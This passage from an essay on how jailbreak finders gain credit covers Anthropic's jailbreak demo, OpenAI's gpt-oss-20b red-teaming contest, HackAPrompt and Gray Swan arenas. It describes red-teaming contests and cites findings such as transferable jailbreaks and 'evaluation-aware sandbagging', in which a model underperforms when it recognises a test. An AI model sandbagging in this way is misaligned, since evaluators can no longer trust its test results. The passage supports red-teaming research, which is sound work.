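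In the Anthropic paper, Sharma and colleagues cite one well-known breaker, Pliny the Liberator, whose collection of jailbreaks on the code-sharing site GitHub they credit as the source of a famous universal jailbreak. Pliny got a formal citation, under a pseudonym, for a method he had made public, while the people who reported methods to Anthropic in confidence were thanked as a group.

Researchers mostly cite things that readers can look up, which rewards breakers for publishing working jailbreaks, the thing developers least want them to do. Academic writing already has a partial solution, the "personal communication", which credits a named person for unpublished information. With the finder's agreement, a developer could credit a confidential report this way without revealing anything about the method.

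Tagliabue was credited in the HackAPrompt paper and, less than two years later, won a prize in Anthropic's public demo. Anthropic named the winners on its results page on 18 February 2025, five days after posting the results. The page shows what Tagliabue achieved but not how. The HackAPrompt paper explains the subject in depth, but its main text doesn't make clear what Tagliabue contributed. A doctoral committee would therefore learn more from both than from either alone.

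Organizers also tend to thank only the winners by name. Two other people in the demo passed seven of the eight levels, and Anthropic didn't name them.

### A contest that required written work

In August 2025 OpenAI ran a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, and required a written report with every entry. The target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released the day the contest opened. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter. The prize fund was $500,000. Turkmenportal, a regional news site, reported that ten winning teams would share it equally, or $50,000 each.

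Each team could submit up to five distinct problems and had to describe each one in enough detail for others to reproduce it. *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, an online summary of the rules, says the written report had to cover the team's strategy, how it found the problems, its tools, the threat it saw and the lessons it learned. Teams also had to upload their findings as datasets, and could add a notebook of code that reproduced them.

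These rules covered most of the five functions. Other people could check the findings, the report showed what the team understood, and a public report gave readers something to cite. The report may not last as long as a paper in an archive, because it depends on Kaggle keeping the page online.

The choice of an open-weight model helped too. Developers regularly change the models they host, so a jailbreak that worked in March may be impossible to check in June. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss-20b can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. But OpenAI can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so publishing a weakness helps both researchers and anyone who wants to misuse the model for as long as those copies are in use. Requiring public reports made sense for a fairly small model, but would be much riskier for a powerful one.

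*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a news item from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, reports that more than 5,900 people took part in the challenge and submitted over 600 entries. The prize fund was about $85 per participant, almost the same as in Gray Swan's two 2025 contests. Competitors therefore earned no more on average, but they had a piece of work they could show to other people.

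MCML published the news item because the team of one of its junior members, Shuo Chen, had placed in the top 20. The item gives the title of the team's work, describes the subject and is filed under both awards and research. Only the top ten shared the prize money, so Chen's team may have received public credit but no prize money, whereas the winner of a private bounty is paid but can't say what for.

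The winners and some of the runners-up could also present their work. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant who writes as ndurner, describes a closing workshop where researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic gave talks and fifteen teams then presented. ndurner's favourite project, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., included code with clear instructions and an analysis of the model's internal activity. Their finding also held for another OpenAI model, o4-mini, so even readers with no interest in gpt-oss-20b can learn from the project.

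ndurner himself received an honourable mention. The judges praised his work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs worse when it appears to recognise a test. ndurner later announced a longer technical report that would clarify and extend his entry. Someone who has published a finding can keep improving it, and readers can follow the changes. A breaker can't do much to improve a rank after a contest closes.

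Companies can use this kind of credit too. Holistic AI, which sells AI risk management software, announced that it was among the ten winners and used the result to promote its platform.

The contest had weaknesses as a source of credit. Two days after the launch, Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI wanted new vulnerabilities but had not made clear which ones it already knew about. An entrant could do careful work and lose because OpenAI already knew about the problem. Weedon also asked OpenAI to explain how it would act on the findings, and whether they would lead to changes or just more documents. This matters for credit because a finding is more impressive if it changed a product, and usually only the developer knows whether it did.

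The prize panel also may not have examined each claim as closely as a journal's reviewers would, because it had to choose the ten best entries from more than 600. Academics may reasonably give a Kaggle report less weight than a published paper.

Other contests have also judged written reports. At DEF CON, a large hacker conference, a panel judged the flaws that competitors reported in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. One winner received a prize and also wrote an account of the contest, which CSET, a university research centre, published on its website.

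### Whether a jailbreak contains enough for a paper

Most individual jailbreaks aren't worth a paper. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts in their data that work only some of the time, and they warn that others may stop working as models change. The 2025 agent challenge produced about 62,000 breaks, and papers on most of them would have taught reviewers nothing new.

However, a large collection of breaks can reveal things that no single break does. Schulhoff and colleagues used the HackAPrompt entries and earlier research to describe 29 separate techniques and how they relate to each other. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer often share weaknesses, which an individual competitor could hardly have shown. The organisers deserve credit for doing this analysis, but they couldn't have done it without the competitors' attacks.

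Some single attacks also work across different requests and models. One attack from the agent challenge, with only the harmful request changed, worked on 58% of the behaviours the researchers tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those they tested on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A good explanation of why it worked on both models could well be a research finding. The paper prints a shortened version of the attack and calls its writer "Attacker 4".

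The objection is right about most prompts, but it is much weaker against a good explanation of why a prompt works. Arenas don't request explanations or award points for them, so competitors have little reason to spend time on one when they could be attempting another break. OpenAI's contest did request explanations, and it received more than 600 reports in three weeks. Many were probably unremarkable, but the contest gave people who had something to explain a reason to write it down.

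The main obstacle is the time needed for reading. Reviewing the 62,000 breaks at ten minutes each would take more than 10,000 hours, while reading 600 reports at an hour each would take 600 hours. An arena could reduce the work further by asking for reports only from people whose attacks succeeded on many models, whom it could identify from its own data.

Organisers could credit people for findings too small for a paper by publishing an optional list of contributors with the dataset, or by crediting specific discoveries in the acknowledgements, as the HackAPrompt organisers did. Listing thousands of competitors as authors would make little sense, because most would have had no part in the analysis or the writing. It would help if organisers announced before a contest what a competitor must do to become an author, so that competitors could decide whether to spend their time collecting breaks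 or studying one properly.

### Interviews, certificates and paid testing

Programmes also offer routes into work. Gray Swan and AISI offered fast-tracked interviews to the top ten in the 2025 challenge, and they could check what a high rank meant by reading the person's attacks. Gray Swan held the attacks, while AISI had reviewed the disputed ones and, as Gray Swan reported afterwards, helped to calibrate the automated judges.

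Most other employers can't do this. A bank that wants someone to test its AI agents sees a screen name and a number. It could ask the applicant for an explanation, but only if it had already decided to interview them.

The best evidence of what a rank is worth would be how many people took up the 2025 offer and how many got jobs. Gray Swan and AISI could release these figures without naming anyone.

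Kahn reports that participants in Gray Swan's relaunched Arena can use its training certificates to show their skills. The certificates may help someone with no other record, but they mainly show that a person has completed the training. Their value will depend on whether employers have heard of Gray Swan and think its standards are high. The company's invitations to top performers to do paid testing are probably worth more, since they bring income and experience.

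Arena competitors can also add the missing explanation themselves. The 2025 rules required them to keep their attacks private until 6 May, 30 days after the contest, and mention no later restriction. A competitor could then write an article explaining why one attack worked and point to the leaderboard as evidence of their skill. Carnahan, one of the HackAPrompt winners, wrote a blog post about what he learned from that contest, and Schulhoff and colleagues list it among their references. A participant in a private biology bounty would need the developer's permission to write about a jailbreak.

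### When a rank is enough

A rank may be all the credit someone needs for a practical testing job. It only has to get them an interview, where the employer can judge their skill by watching them test a model.

Ranks also open the field to people who would struggle to enter it through a university. Arenas don't require a degree, and anyone with a computer and some free time can build a record. The Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original Arena is one example, but this is a single story from Matt Fredrikson, who runs the company. It doesn't show how often outsiders reach the top or what the rank led to. Fredrikson also told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. He may well be right, even though attacking agents now takes more technical skill.

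Authorship has been less open, at least in the HackAPrompt paper. All four winners on its author list gave a university affiliation. Four people are too few to prove much, and students may have had more time or more interest in writing. But a contest that offered only authorship might attract mainly people who already knew how to use a publication credit.

Academic selection committees rarely watch applicants work, so they read what applicants have written and ask other academics about them. A high contest rank might make a committee curious, but it doesn't show that the applicant can frame a question, choose a fair test or explain a result. It also doesn't show people who award research grants that an applicant can plan and finish a project. Some visa schemes for skilled migrants count prizes and press coverage as well as publications, so a contest win under the applicant's own name could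 help even without a paper. These judgements are based on how such applications usually work, because there is little evidence on what has happened to breakers who made them.

The value of the same reward therefore depends on who receives it. An established researcher with many papers may be happy to take $35,000 and say nothing about the work. A recent graduate who spends three months on the same work may end up with more money than they have ever had, but also a gap in their record when they need something to show. An experienced tester with no interest in academia might not care about the gap.

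Developers could find out how much breakers value publication by letting winners choose, for example, between $35,000 with full confidentiality and $25,000 with the right to publish a redacted account once the developer has fixed the weakness. If nearly everyone took the larger sum, then for most entrants money would be a good substitute for publication. If many gave up $10,000 for the right to publish, developers would have a strong reason to offer that right to every winner, since it might attract good breakers whom the current terms put off.
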